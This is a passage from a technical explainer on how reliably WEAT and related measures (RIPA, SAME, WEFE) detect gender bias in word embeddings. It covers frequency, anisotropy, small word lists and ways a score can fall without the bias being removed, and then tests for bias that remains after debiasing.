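Unless c is zero, the result is zero only if x and y are equally long. Theory and experiments had both suggested that the square of a vector's length depends linearly on the logarithm of the word's probability in the corpus:

|x|² = α₁ log p(x) + α₂

Equal lengths therefore require equal frequencies, so WEAT scores an unbiased word as equally associated with x and y only if x and y are equally common (their Proposition 1).

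Suppose w has an inner product of 3 with both x and y, and the lengths of w, x and y are 3, 4 and 5, respectively. The cosines are 3/12 = 0.25 and 3/15 = 0.20, so this unbiased word scores 0.05. That is as large as the average association of the science words in the earlier worked example.

A full WEAT subtracts one target list's scores from the other's, so some of this error cancels, and all of it would if every science and arts word had the same value of c / |w|. But suppose the arts words are also unbiased and have an inner product of 1.5 with both x and y, perhaps because they occur less often near words for people of either gender. With the same lengths, each arts word scores 0.025 and each science word 0.05. The scores don't vary within either list, so d is 2, its maximum, although none of the words is biased.

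The proof assumes one-word lists and an embedding without error, but real embeddings have some error. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because "man" and "woman", or "boy" and "girl", are about equally common in most corpora. Pleasant and unpleasant words may not be equally common, so the tests on names and age, which use these lists, are more exposed to the problem than tests 7 and 8.

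Word frequency alone can affect a bias score. In 2022 Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of a corpus, which destroys its associations but keeps each word's frequency. Measures based on skip-gram and GloVe still tended to find male bias in frequent words, so that bias must have come from the measures. A similar effect could mislead a study that uses names to compare regions. A group's names will be rare in text from places where few of its members live, so a score there may reflect the size of the group's local population as well as the writers' attitudes.

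Checking for this means counting how often the attribute words occur in the training corpus, or comparing the average vector lengths of the two lists when the corpus is unavailable. If they differ much, the evaluator can build lists matched for frequency and repeat the test. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose another measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA), which for a single pair is

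RIPA = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

RIPA is zero for the unbiased word above, as it should be, but it requires the original vector lengths. Many released embeddings, and all that have gone through hard debiasing, have every vector rescaled to length 1, and RIPA cannot undo the frequency effect in those.

RIPA does not remove the dependence on word lists either. In theory the choice of pair should hardly matter if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. But in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the ten pairs agreed with one another no better under RIPA (a kappa of 0.42) than under cosines, and "surgeon" leaned male with she–he but female with woman–man. Real gender pairs evidently don't meet the condition closely enough. Du and colleagues found low consistency between RIPA, the cosine difference and a third measure that counts male and female words among a word's neighbours, although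 scores from any two of them correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. A disagreement between WEAT and RIPA is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that either is wrong. If the reduction disappears once the lists match in frequency, though, the evaluator should not attribute it to debiasing.

### Randomness in training

Embedding algorithms start from random vectors, so two training runs on the same text produce different embeddings. To measure the effect on bias scores, Du and colleagues trained 32 embeddings with different random seeds for each combination of three corpora and two algorithms (skip-gram and GloVe). For each word they computed the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if the word's scores hardly change from run to run. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

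Most words had reliability scores above 0.6. With skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, about one in 10,000 common words scored below 0.5, compared with one in 1,000 across the full vocabulary. Reliability was higher for frequent words, and for singular gender pairs such as boy–girl than for plural pairs such as boys–girls. The choice of algorithm explained 18% of the variation in reliability between words, and the choice of corpus only 1%. Random seeds are therefore a smaller concern than word lists, at least for common words. Tests that use rare names are the most vulnerable to variation between seeds.

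Repeated training runs can agree with each other and still distort the associations in the corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association of words in Wikipedia text with their association in skip-gram vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength barely changed, but individual words changed a good deal. The male association of "ballpark", for example, fell from 0.254 in the text to 0.050 in the embedding. For 68 stereotyped words, the average strength rose from 0.253 to 0.450. Two algorithms trained on identical text can therefore produce different WEAT scores.

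The random seed matters more for some debiasing methods than for others. Hard debiasing and Attract-Repel edit existing vectors, so the evaluator can compare each embedding with its own edited version, and the randomness of training affects both alike. Balancing the corpus or training GN-GloVe produces new vectors, whose scores would differ somewhat from the original's even if the method did nothing, so comparing a single pair of embeddings is not enough to show that the method changed the score.

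For those methods, the evaluator should train perhaps five or ten embeddings with and without debiasing, and report the average and range of d for each. Du and colleagues scored individual words, so their figures do not show how much d will vary. If the average drop is no larger than the usual difference between two runs of the ordinary embedding, there is no reduction to explain. A downloaded embedding is a single run, so its users cannot tell how typical it is unless they can retrain it.

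### The number of words

The WEAT lists are short samples from the many words that could represent science, old age or pleasantness. The p-value takes account of the number of target words, but d does not, so the same d can be strong evidence in one test and weak evidence in another. If associations vary roughly normally, p falls below 0.05 at about these values:

| Words in each target list | Tests | Smallest d with p below 0.05 |
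|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 (diseases) | 1.0 |
| 8 | 6, 7, 8 and 10 (gender and age) | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4 and 5 (names from the hiring study) | 0.6 |
| 25 | 1 and 2 (flowers, instruments) | 0.5 |
| 32 | 3 (names) | 0.4 |

Most debiasing papers rely on the gender tests, which have some of the shortest word lists. With eight words in each list, even an effect size (d) of 0.8 is compatible with no difference.

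Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, argue that even the p-value gives false confidence, because it is computed from averaged cosines and ignores the spread of the individual ones. They simulated a test with eight words in every list, drawing all the cosines from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, so that no real difference existed. They picked out a sample with an effect size (d) of 1.27 and reported that about 38% of 10,000 such simulations gave a score at least as extreme.

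That percentage is almost certainly wrong. The formula for d gives about 1%, and permuting the words in their own sample gave a p-value of 0.0086. Their plot of simulated scores also has an axis that runs to 5, although d cannot exceed 2, which suggests a scaling error. In this simulation, a d of 1.27 is rare when there is no real association, so the permutation test works roughly as it should.

Other parts of their criticism do not depend on the simulation. The permutation test never varies the attribute words, so the p-value doesn't measure how the result would change with eight different male and female words. In the sample with a d of 1.27, the two target lists differed only slightly in their average distance to one attribute list (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.061), and for the other attribute list the interval included zero.

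Their alternative uses the individual cosine distances. For each word that stands for a social group, such as "muslim" or "priest", a statistical model estimates four average distances: to the stereotypes of that group, to the stereotypes of other groups, to neutral words, and to ordinary words about people. The model assumes that the averages for individual words cluster around an overall average for each category, which keeps a few odd words from dominating. It produces a range of plausible values instead of a single score.

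The model produced fairly wide ranges and modest differences between the categories when applied to religion, gender and race in three embeddings. The words closest to "muslim" included the stereotypes "terrorist" and "violent", while "priest" was closest to ordinary words about people, with no clear pattern. WEAT has no control words for comparison, so it cannot show whether a group is unusually close to a stereotype or just close to words about people in general.

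An evaluator can test a debiasing method by measuring how much each target word's association changed after debiasing. Permuting these changes between the science and arts lists shows whether one list moved relative to the other by more than chance would explain. Resampling both the target words and the attribute words gives an interval for the change in d that covers the uncertainty from both choices of words. If that interval includes zero, the test has not shown a reduction, and the evaluator needs longer lists.

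### The geometry of the embedding

WEAT uses the cosine between two word vectors as a measure of how related the words are. This works best when the embedding is isotropic, meaning that its vectors vary about equally in all directions. In an anisotropic embedding, the vectors lie in a narrow region, so even unrelated words have high cosines. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* measured the average cosine between 2,000 randomly sampled vectors in seven models. It was 0.06 for word2vec and 0.19 for GloVe, but 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2, where practically all vectors point the same way.

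High cosines change a WEAT score only if the distortion affects some of the listed words more than others, which can happen if a few directions with very large variance dominate every cosine. A constant added to every cosine cancels in the subtraction, and shrinking every cosine by the same factor leaves d unchanged.

Whitening is a way of evening out the directions. The study takes up to 100,000 reference vectors, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and replaces every vector x with

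z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Subtracting the mean removes what all the vectors have in common. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) then shrinks the vectors along directions in which they vary a lot and stretches them along directions in which they vary little, so that the variance is equal in every direction. Several transformations achieve this, and the study uses ZCA whitening, the one that moves the vectors least. Subtracting the mean can change cosines a lot by itself. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the mean is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

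The study ran Caliskan and colleagues' ten tests on all seven models before and after whitening. For the contextual models it gave each word a single vector by averaging over up to 20 sentences. Two of the models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained further with SimCSE, a method that spreads vectors more evenly. Of the 70 results, 22 crossed the threshold of p = 0.05:

| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Tests that lost significance | Tests that gained it |
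|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.06 | 3, 7, 8 | none |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 3 | none |
| BERT with SimCSE | 0.39 | 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| RoBERTa with SimCSE | 0.48 | 2, 9 | 10 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 8 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | none | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 9 |

Twelve associations vanished and ten appeared, so an uncorrected score is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Crossing the threshold does not always mean a large change. On test 3, for example, the effect size d for BERT with SimCSE only fell from 0.50 to 0.32. But some changes were drastic, such as GPT-2's move from −0.87 to 1.05 on the instruments and weapons test.

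Eight of the twelve losses were in the race tests, but this count may exaggerate the pattern. Tests 4 and 5 have identical effect sizes in both static embeddings, although test 5 should use shorter attribute lists. If the study used the same lists for both tests, it counted some results twice.

There is good evidence that whitening makes the scores more valid for the most anisotropic models. It raised the rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human judgements of relatedness on WordSim-353, a standard benchmark, from 0.26 to 0.62. Only after whitening did GPT-2's scores also show a preference for flowers over insects, which nearly everyone shares and which we would expect to find in any model of English.

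The case is much weaker for word2vec, which was already almost isotropic. Whitening lowered its correlation from 0.69 to 0.66 on WordSim-353 and raised it from 0.44 to 0.47 on SimLex-999. Yet d fell from 0.97 to 0.09 for maths and arts and from 1.14 to 0.59 for science and arts. Whitening did not clearly make the cosines a better measure of meaning, so there is little reason to believe that the lower scores are the correct ones. GloVe, by contrast, improved on both benchmarks and kept its significant results on the same two tests.

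Whitening can also erase an expected association. In RoBERTa with SimCSE, the effect size d for instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15. This may be because directions with little variance contain mostly noise, and stretching them gives that noise as much weight as everything else. The study used one reference corpus and one setting for the constant that limits this stretching, and did not test how much either choice affects the scores. It sensibly recommends reporting whitened scores next to the original ones.

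Hard debiasing leaves very little variance along the gender direction, so whitening computed from the debiased vectors would stretch that direction and magnify the gender differences that remain between words such as "he" and "she". The scores before and after debiasing would then be on different scales. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating μ and Σ once, from the original embedding, and applying the same transformation to both embeddings. If bias falls when measured with the unwhitened cosines but not with the whitened ones, or the reverse, the evaluator should report the disagreement and not claim a reduction, unless a benchmark such as WordSim-353 gives a clear reason to trust one set of cosines over the other.

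## Ways to change a WEAT score without changing the bias

A WEAT score can fall after debiasing, and fall again on every retrained embedding, while the words remain as gendered as before. This is possible because of how the effect size combines the associations of individual words. For two target lists of equal length, and with the population standard deviation, the formula for d rearranges to

d = D / √(v + D²/4)

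where D is the difference between the two lists' mean associations and v is the average variance within the lists. In the worked example with science and arts words, D is 0.05 and v is 0.0005, so d is 1.49. A debiasing method can lower d by reducing D or by increasing v, and neither requires the individual words to become less gendered. The person running the test can also change both quantities by picking different words, without touching the embedding.

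### Choosing the lists

Ethayarajh and colleagues considered the extreme case of one word in each list. A single word has no variance, so v is zero and d is always 2 or −2, however small D is (their Proposition 2). With the sample standard deviation it is 1.41 or −1.41. The embedding determines only the sign, and a different choice of attribute words can reverse it:

| Target words | Attribute words | D | d | p | Their reading |
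|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0.0 | door more male |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0.0 | door more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2 | 0.0 | dog more male |
| dog, cat | actress, actor | −0.075 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0.0 | dog more female |

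In the last row, a difference of 0.001 produces the largest possible effect size.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call the results with a p of 0.0 highly significant, but two target words allow only two splits. If the actual split gives the larger statistic, no split exceeds it and p is 0. Otherwise the other split exceeds it and p is 0.5. Counting ties would change these values to 0.5 and 1, so none of the results is significant. The "inconclusive" rows also result from the order of the lists. With "boyish" first, "door" would be more male-associated, with a d of 2 and a p of 0. Two of the three attribute pairs therefore give the same result for "door", and only man–woman gives the opposite one. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between gender pairs for professions.

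Nobody would publish a test with one word in each list, and longer lists leave less room for manipulation, but they still leave some. Suppose a developer reports only two of the four science words and two of the four arts words in the worked example. In the same embedding, d is 1.95 with "physics" and "chemistry" against "novel" and "drama", but 0.89 with "experiment" and "astronomy" against "poetry" and "dance". All eight words are reasonable choices for their subjects.

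Trying many lists and reporting the best result has a similar effect. A developer who tries a useless method on 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of finding at least one reduction that is significant at the 5% level. Developers should therefore report every list they tried, as well as fixing the lists in advance. A reader who has the vectors can check whether a reduction depends on a few words by recomputing d before and after debiasing for a few hundred random halves of the lists. If it does, the reduction will vary widely between halves.

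### Widening the spread

Suppose a debiasing method changes the associations in the worked example as follows:

| Science words | Before | After | Arts words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.08 | 0.20 | poetry | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| chemistry | 0.06 | 0.10 | dance | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| experiment | 0.04 | −0.02 | novel | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| astronomy | 0.02 | −0.08 | drama | −0.03 | −0.13 |

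The science words still have a mean of 0.05 and the arts words a mean of 0, so D has not changed. But v has risen from 0.0005 to 0.0117, which lowers d from 1.49 to 0.45 and raises p from 0.014 to 0.27. A paper could present this as a 70% reduction in bias and a loss of significance, even though the average absolute association has nearly tripled, from 0.035 to 0.10.

This can happen by accident, because noise also widens the spread. If a method adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of τ to the words' associations, v rises by about τ². In the worked example, a τ of 0.058 halves d. A damaged embedding can therefore get a better WEAT score than a good one.

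Debiasing does sometimes damage embeddings. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) reports WEAT scores for its own method, but it also asked people to rate analogies generated from the original embedding and from six debiased versions. Higher ratings are better in both columns:

| Embedding | Absence of gender bias | Semantic validity |
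|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.447 | 0.875 |
| Hard-Debias | 0.491 | 0.652 |
| ATT-Debias | 0.610 | 0.761 |
| CPT-Debias | 0.552 | 0.827 |
| GP-GN-Debias | 0.328 | 0.421 |
| CF-Debias-LA (the paper's own) | 0.644 | 0.683 |
| CF-Debias-KA (the paper's own) | 0.615 | 0.744 |

All six debiased versions produced less sensible analogies than the original, and raters also found GP-GN-Debias more biased than the original. The standard deviations are between 0.11 and 0.24, so the smaller differences, such as the one between the original and Hard-Debias in the first column, mean little. Ratings like these are useful because they aren't computed from the cosines that WEAT uses.

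An evaluator can detect a change in spread by reporting d together with D, the standard deviation within each list, and the average absolute association. A score on a benchmark such as WordSim-353 helps show whether noise caused the change.

Spread can also make comparisons between word lists misleading. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, scored stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The male and female jobs were clearly separate in a short list and only almost separable in a longer one, yet d was higher for the longer list. A higher d therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model divides jobs more cleanly by gender.

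### Associations that cancel

Strong associations in opposite directions can cancel. If both lists contain one word at 0.30 and one at −0.30, d is zero.

Changing a single word can bring a WEAT score to zero. Suppose a method leaves "physics", "chemistry" and "experiment" alone but moves the association of "astronomy" from 0.02 to −0.18. The science words then have a mean association of zero, d is zero and p is 0.49, although three of the four words keep their full association and the fourth is more gendered than any word was before. A method such as Attract-Repel, which moves individually listed words, could have a similar effect if it pushed some of them past neutral. Dropping each word in turn reveals the problem, because d returns to 1.68 without "astronomy".

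A shift that all the words share does not change d. For example, adding 0.10 to all eight associations leaves D and v as they were. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), calls such a common lean "skew" and proves that d does not detect it. A debiasing method could therefore remove a general lean towards men from every occupation, or introduce one, without changing the score.

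All these cases are visible in a plot of the individual associations, with one row of points for each target list before and after debiasing. The points move towards zero if the method worked and move apart if it widened the spread. Cancellation leaves points far from zero on both sides, and skew puts nearly all of them on one side.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Schröder and colleagues (2024) set two formal requirements for a bias score. A score is "unbiased-trustworthy" if it takes the value for "no bias" only when every target word is equally similar, on average, to each group's attribute words. It is "magnitude-comparable" if its largest and smallest possible values do not depend on the attribute words.

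The association of a single word, s, meets the first requirement, because s is zero exactly when the two average similarities are equal. It fails the second. If a and b are the averages of the male and female attribute vectors, each first scaled to length 1, then

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, a − b) × |a − b|

so s can never exceed |a − b|, which differs between embeddings. The effect size has the opposite properties. It always lies between −2 and 2, but it can be zero when every word is biased, which Schröder and colleagues proved with a four-word example like the cancelling one above. It also has no value when all the target words have the same association, because the standard deviation is then zero. A perfectly neutral embedding therefore has no effect size.

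The formula for s also shows a weakness in D, the natural companion of d. If a method moves the male and female attribute words closer together, |a − b| shrinks, and every s and D shrink in proportion, even if the direction between the attribute words and all the target words stay the same. This leaves d unchanged. The fall in D is arguably a real reduction in bias, since "physics" is now more nearly equidistant from "he" and "she", but it does not measure how "physics" relates to the other science words or to gendered words outside the lists. Reporting |a − b| before and after debiasing shows how much of the fall in D comes from the attribute words moving closer together.

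These theorems prove less than the names of the two properties suggest. Schröder and colleagues count a set of words as biased if even one word in it is biased. Hardly any word in a real embedding is exactly equidistant from two groups, so nearly every set counts as biased. The first property concerns only scores of exactly zero, so it does not show how far to trust a small score. The second guarantees only that scores have the same minimum and maximum in different embeddings, so two embeddings with a d of 1 can still have associations of very different sizes.

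Still, their practical conclusion is sound: WEAT can confirm a bias but cannot show that there is none. For d to be close to 2, nearly all the words in one list must have higher associations than those in the other. This seldom happens by chance with eight or more words in each list, and the p-value measures how often it would. A high d on lists chosen in advance is therefore good evidence that the lists differ, if the attribute words are about equally frequent. A low d has many possible explanations, including noise, cancellation, skew and words that the lists leave out. May and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that SEAT, their sentence-level version, could reveal bias but not rule it out, yet debiasing papers rely on low scores.

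### Debiasing on the words of the test

A reduction can also be real for the words in the test and absent elsewhere. Hard debiasing illustrates how this comes about. WEAT's attribute direction is a − b, and hard debiasing removes the gender direction g from the target words. Afterwards, only the part of a − b at right angles to g can contribute to s, so the largest possible association falls from |a − b| to

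|a − b| × √(1 − c²)

where c is the cosine between a − b and g. If c is 0.95, the limit falls to 31% of its former value. If c is 0.70, it falls only to 71%. The reduction depends partly on how closely the gender words in the test resemble those in the debiasing method.

The equalising step can add to this effect, because it makes the two words in a pair differ only along g. If the attribute lists consist entirely of equalised pairs and the method has neutralised all the target words, every s is exactly zero, whatever else the embedding contains. The effect size d is then zero divided by zero. In practice, tiny rounding errors replace the zeros, and their ratio can be almost any value between −2 and 2.

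The standard word lists for hard debiasing and WEAT overlap heavily. Hard debiasing estimates the gender direction g from ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, girl–boy, daughter–son, mother–father, female–male, gal–guy, herself–himself and Mary–John. These pairs contain 12 of the 16 gendered attribute words in test 7, on maths and arts, and 8 of the 16 in test 8, on science and arts. Some overlap is unavoidable even without any intent to game the test, since any list of gendered words will probably include "man" and "woman", but it still makes the test easier to pass.

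Overlap between the words used for debiasing and the test's target words is harder to justify. In the extreme case, a program could bring the score to about zero by editing only the vectors for a test's 16 target words, while words outside the test, such as "biology" and "ballet", stayed as gendered as before. A milder version occurs when a method trains on words closely related to the test words, such as "scientist" and "scientific" for a test that contains "science".

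A WEAT can also miss bias in words that a debiasing method skips. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the list of gender-specific words that hard debiasing leaves unchanged included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". They measured how far the difference between the first two words of an analogy extends along the gender direction. By this measure, 80.0% of the strong stereotyped analogies remained after debiasing, compared with 16.5% of the strong legitimate ones, such as king–queen. When they kept the same projection but changed the rule for choosing which words to edit, 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the legitimate ones remained. A WEAT whose target words were all among the edited ones would have missed the original method's failure.

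To check for fitting, an evaluator needs words that the method has not used. One way is to collect perhaps 40 science words, 40 arts words and 20 gender pairs, and randomly set half of each aside before debiasing. Related forms such as "science" and "scientific" should go into the same half, and so should both members of a gender pair. This allows four comparisons:

| Target words | Gender words | What a reduction here suggests |
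|---|---|---|
| Used in debiasing | Used in debiasing | The method did what it was built to do |
| Held out | Used in debiasing | The effect extends to other science and arts words |
| Used in debiasing | Held out | The effect extends to other expressions of gender |
| Held out | Held out | The effect extends to both |

A reduction that appears only in the first row results from fitting. The guarantee that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved for projection covers only the pairs that define the projection, so there is no theoretical reason to assume that the reduction will extend to the last two rows. If the reduction appears in all four rows, the cosines have changed more generally, but gender may still be recoverable from the vectors in other ways, as Gonen and Goldberg found.

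### Deliberate and accidental cases

There appears to be no documented case of a developer manipulating a WEAT score to pass off a biased embedding as fair. Ethayarajh and colleagues contrived their word lists for "door" and "curtain" to expose a weakness in WEAT, and they do not accuse anyone else of contriving lists. Researchers who overbias an embedding also change its score deliberately, but by changing the associations themselves.

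Accidental cases are easier to explain. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020) observe in *WEFE* that researchers usually propose a bias measure together with a particular debiasing method, and that a method that does well on one measure may not do well on another. A team that designs both will tend to use the same idea of gender in each, often with the same words. Without intending to deceive, it may also adjust the method until the score improves and drop the settings that did not help.

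Noise can lower a WEAT score whether or not someone added it deliberately. The resulting scores look the same and the same checks expose both, so intent matters for assigning blame but not for evaluating the result. Intent does affect which words an outsider can rely on for those checks. If the developer is honest, published lists that the method did not use are sufficient. Otherwise, the evaluator has to choose the held-out words after receiving the final vectors and keep them private.

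### What RIPA repairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing WEAT with RIPA, which projects a word's vector onto the difference between the vectors of two gendered words. RIPA scores one word at a time, so associations cannot cancel unless someone averages the scores. It also does not divide by a standard deviation, so widening the spread cannot lower the score and a tiny difference cannot raise it to 2.

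The score also has a direct interpretation. For a skip-gram embedding that reproduces its co-occurrence statistics exactly,

RIPA = log[p(w|x) / p(w|y)] / (λ |x − y|)

where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x and λ is a constant that is about 1 in practice. If a word is three times as likely to occur near "she" as near "he", and the vectors for "she" and "he" are 4 apart, its RIPA is about 1.10/4 = 0.27. An evaluator can compare this with counts from the corpus, which is how Ethayarajh and colleagues found that skip-gram amplifies some stereotypes. In GloVe, the correction terms that the algorithm learns for each word make the interpretation less clean.

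RIPA's designers deliberately left out a significance test. They argue that whether an association is spurious depends on how often the words occurred together in the corpus, which the vectors do not record. For this reason they call the notion of significance in WEAT "disingenuous". This criticism does not apply to the narrower question of whether the division into two lists matters, which is what the permutation test checks. RIPA users have to judge uncertainty by other means, such as resampling the words.

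With several gender pairs, RIPA uses the first principal component of their differences, just as hard debiasing does to find its gender direction. If both use the same pairs, every neutralised word has a RIPA of zero by definition. RIPA is therefore useless for evaluating hard debiasing unless it uses held-out pairs.

The principal component can also represent the pairs poorly. When Schröder and colleagues computed it from 25 gender pairs in BERT, it mostly reflected two pairs that differed greatly from the rest. Without those two, the component represented the other 23 better. An evaluator can check for this by computing the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the component.

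### What SAME repairs

Schröder and colleagues designed another replacement, Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings (SAME), to meet both of their formal requirements. It first divides each word's association by the distance between the average attribute vectors:

b(w) = s(w, A, B) / |a − b| = cos(w, a − b)

SAME is the average of |b(w)| over all the target words, without dividing them into two lists. Because it ignores the signs, opposite associations cannot cancel. Two further scores keep the signs: the skew is the mean of b(w), and the stereotype score is the standard deviation of b(w). The printed formula for the stereotype score divides by the number of words after taking the square root, which would make the score shrink as the list grew, so implementations should follow the verbal definition.

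The following table applies these scores to variations on the worked example, assuming that |a − b| is 0.5:

| Associations | d | D | SAME | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.49 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Wider spread, same D | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 and −0.30 in both lists | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Original plus 0.10 for every word | 1.49 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
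| Original divided by ten | 1.49 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

SAME rises in the three cases where the associations became stronger and falls in the one where they became weaker. WEAT's effect size d does not move in the right direction in any of the four cases.

To test their scores against a known bias, Schröder and colleagues trained 330 versions of BERT further on sentences such as "he is a nurse", controlling how often each of 258 occupations appeared with male and female pronouns. They compared each score with the proportions in the training text and with the models' predicted pronouns. For individual occupations, SAME and WEAT's s are the same apart from a constant, and both had an average R² of about 0.4 with the training proportions (1 would be perfect agreement). For the whole set of occupations, SAME and its stereotype version tracked the strength of the bias in the predictions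 better than d. Skew was the only score significantly related to the average lean towards one gender, with an R² of just 0.21.

Even the best of these scores missed a good deal of the bias that the researchers put into the models. The researchers suggest that some models represent this bias in a way that a single direction does not capture. The experiment strengthened biases rather than removing them, so it does not show how well SAME would rank debiasing methods.

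They also recomputed each score on random halves of the occupation list. On average, d changed by about 4% of its possible range, and the other scores changed by 0.1% to 0.2% of theirs. This comparison favors SAME because its values can in principle reach 1, but those for a real embedding usually occupy a small part of the possible range, whereas d often covers most of its own.

SAME still uses cosines, so differences in word frequency and a distorted geometry affect it as they affect WEAT. It has only one list of target words, so it does not show whether the stereotype runs in the expected direction. If the attribute lists consist of equalised pairs, SAME is zero for every word that hard debiasing has neutralised. It also cannot reach zero in a noisy embedding. Random associations with a standard deviation of 0.05 have an average absolute size of 0.04, which gives a SAME of 0.08 in the table's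 setting, higher than in the original example. Since noise lowers d and raises SAME, a fall in both is better evidence of debiasing than a fall in either alone.

### Whether different measures agree

The choice of bias measure matters less if different measures rank debiasing methods in the same order. Badilla and colleagues built the Word Embedding Fairness Evaluation framework (WEFE) to make such comparisons. In a 2020 study, they ranked seven embeddings on 25 sets of word lists for gender, ethnicity and religion, using the WEAT statistic S, the effect size d and two other measures. Relative Norm Distance (RND) compares the distances from each attribute word to the average vectors of two social groups. Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB) uses a classifier trained to tell two attribute lists apart, such as positive and negative words, and measures how unevenly its predictions are distributed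 across words for different groups.

For gender, correlations between the published rankings range from 0.43 (S and RNSB) to 0.89 (RND and RNSB). For religion, the correlation between S and RND is −0.25. With only seven embeddings, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so even the agreement on gender is uncertain. S and d differ mainly in that d is divided by the standard deviation, yet the GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia and news text ranked fourth for gender by S and last by d.

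Only one of the seven embeddings was debiased, so the study does not rank debiasing methods. It does allow a comparison between the Google News embedding and its hard-debiased version:

| Word lists | S | d | RND | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 → 0.16 | 0.82 → 0.08 | 0.08 → 0.00 | 0.14 → 0.03 |
| Ethnicity | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 0.12 → 0.05 |
| Religion | 1.04 → 1.05 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.31 → 0.17 |

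All four measures fell in the gender row. Hard debiasing targets only gender, so there is little reason to expect a change in the other two rows, and S and d hardly moved there. But RND fell by 80% or more in those rows and RNSB by about half, probably because hard debiasing rescales all vectors to length 1, and most of the original vectors are longer. Shorter vectors lie closer together, which reduces RND, and they can make the classifier behind RNSB less confident. WEAT avoids this problem because cosines don't depend on length. Evaluators using RND or RNSB should rescale the original vectors to length 1 before comparing.

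Researchers still use these measures together. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026), for example, applies WEAT, RND and RNSB to emoji with different skin tones. Using several measures is better than relying on one score, but agreement between them is weak evidence if they share the same word lists.

Comparing several debiasing methods on several measures, with held-out words, would settle the matter. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *WEFE*, describe a version of their software that makes this experiment practical. The software takes the words for debiasing and the words for measurement as separate inputs, so keeping them separate requires no extra programming. It includes RIPA and five debiasing methods, although they note that there is still no standard way to compare how effective the methods are.

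## Testing for bias that remains after debiasing

Held-out word lists can show whether a lower WEAT score extends beyond the words a debiasing method used. But gender may also remain in the vectors in ways the usual lists do not cover, such as the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg looked for such similarities in hard-debiased word2vec and GN-GloVe. They called both methods mostly superficial because each lowers the usual measure of bias but leaves the underlying information recoverable.

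### The tests of Gonen and Goldberg

To rerun these tests, an evaluator needs both the original and the debiased embeddings. The evaluator labels each word's bias by its projection, in the original embedding, on the direction from "she" to "he". The tests then check whether the debiased vectors still reveal that bias. GN-GloVe has no version from before debiasing, so Gonen and Goldberg compared it with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus.

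They took the 50,000 most frequent entries in each vocabulary and dropped any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation or were longer than 20 characters. They also dropped the words that each method treats as gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

The clustering test uses the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words. The k-means algorithm divides them into two groups using only the distances between their vectors, and the evaluator checks how well the groups match the male and female labels. Random guessing would label about 50% of the words correctly.

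For the neighbour test, the evaluator counts how many of each word's 100 nearest neighbours were originally male-biased, then correlates this count with the word's own original bias. Gonen and Goldberg computed this correlation for the whole vocabulary and for a list of professions.

The third test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from vectors. The probe is a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw a curved boundary between the groups. It trains on 1,000 words (half of them male-biased) chosen at random from the 5,000 most biased, then predicts the labels of the other 4,000.

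| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbours, whole vocabulary, correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours, professions, correlation | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Probe, accuracy on 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

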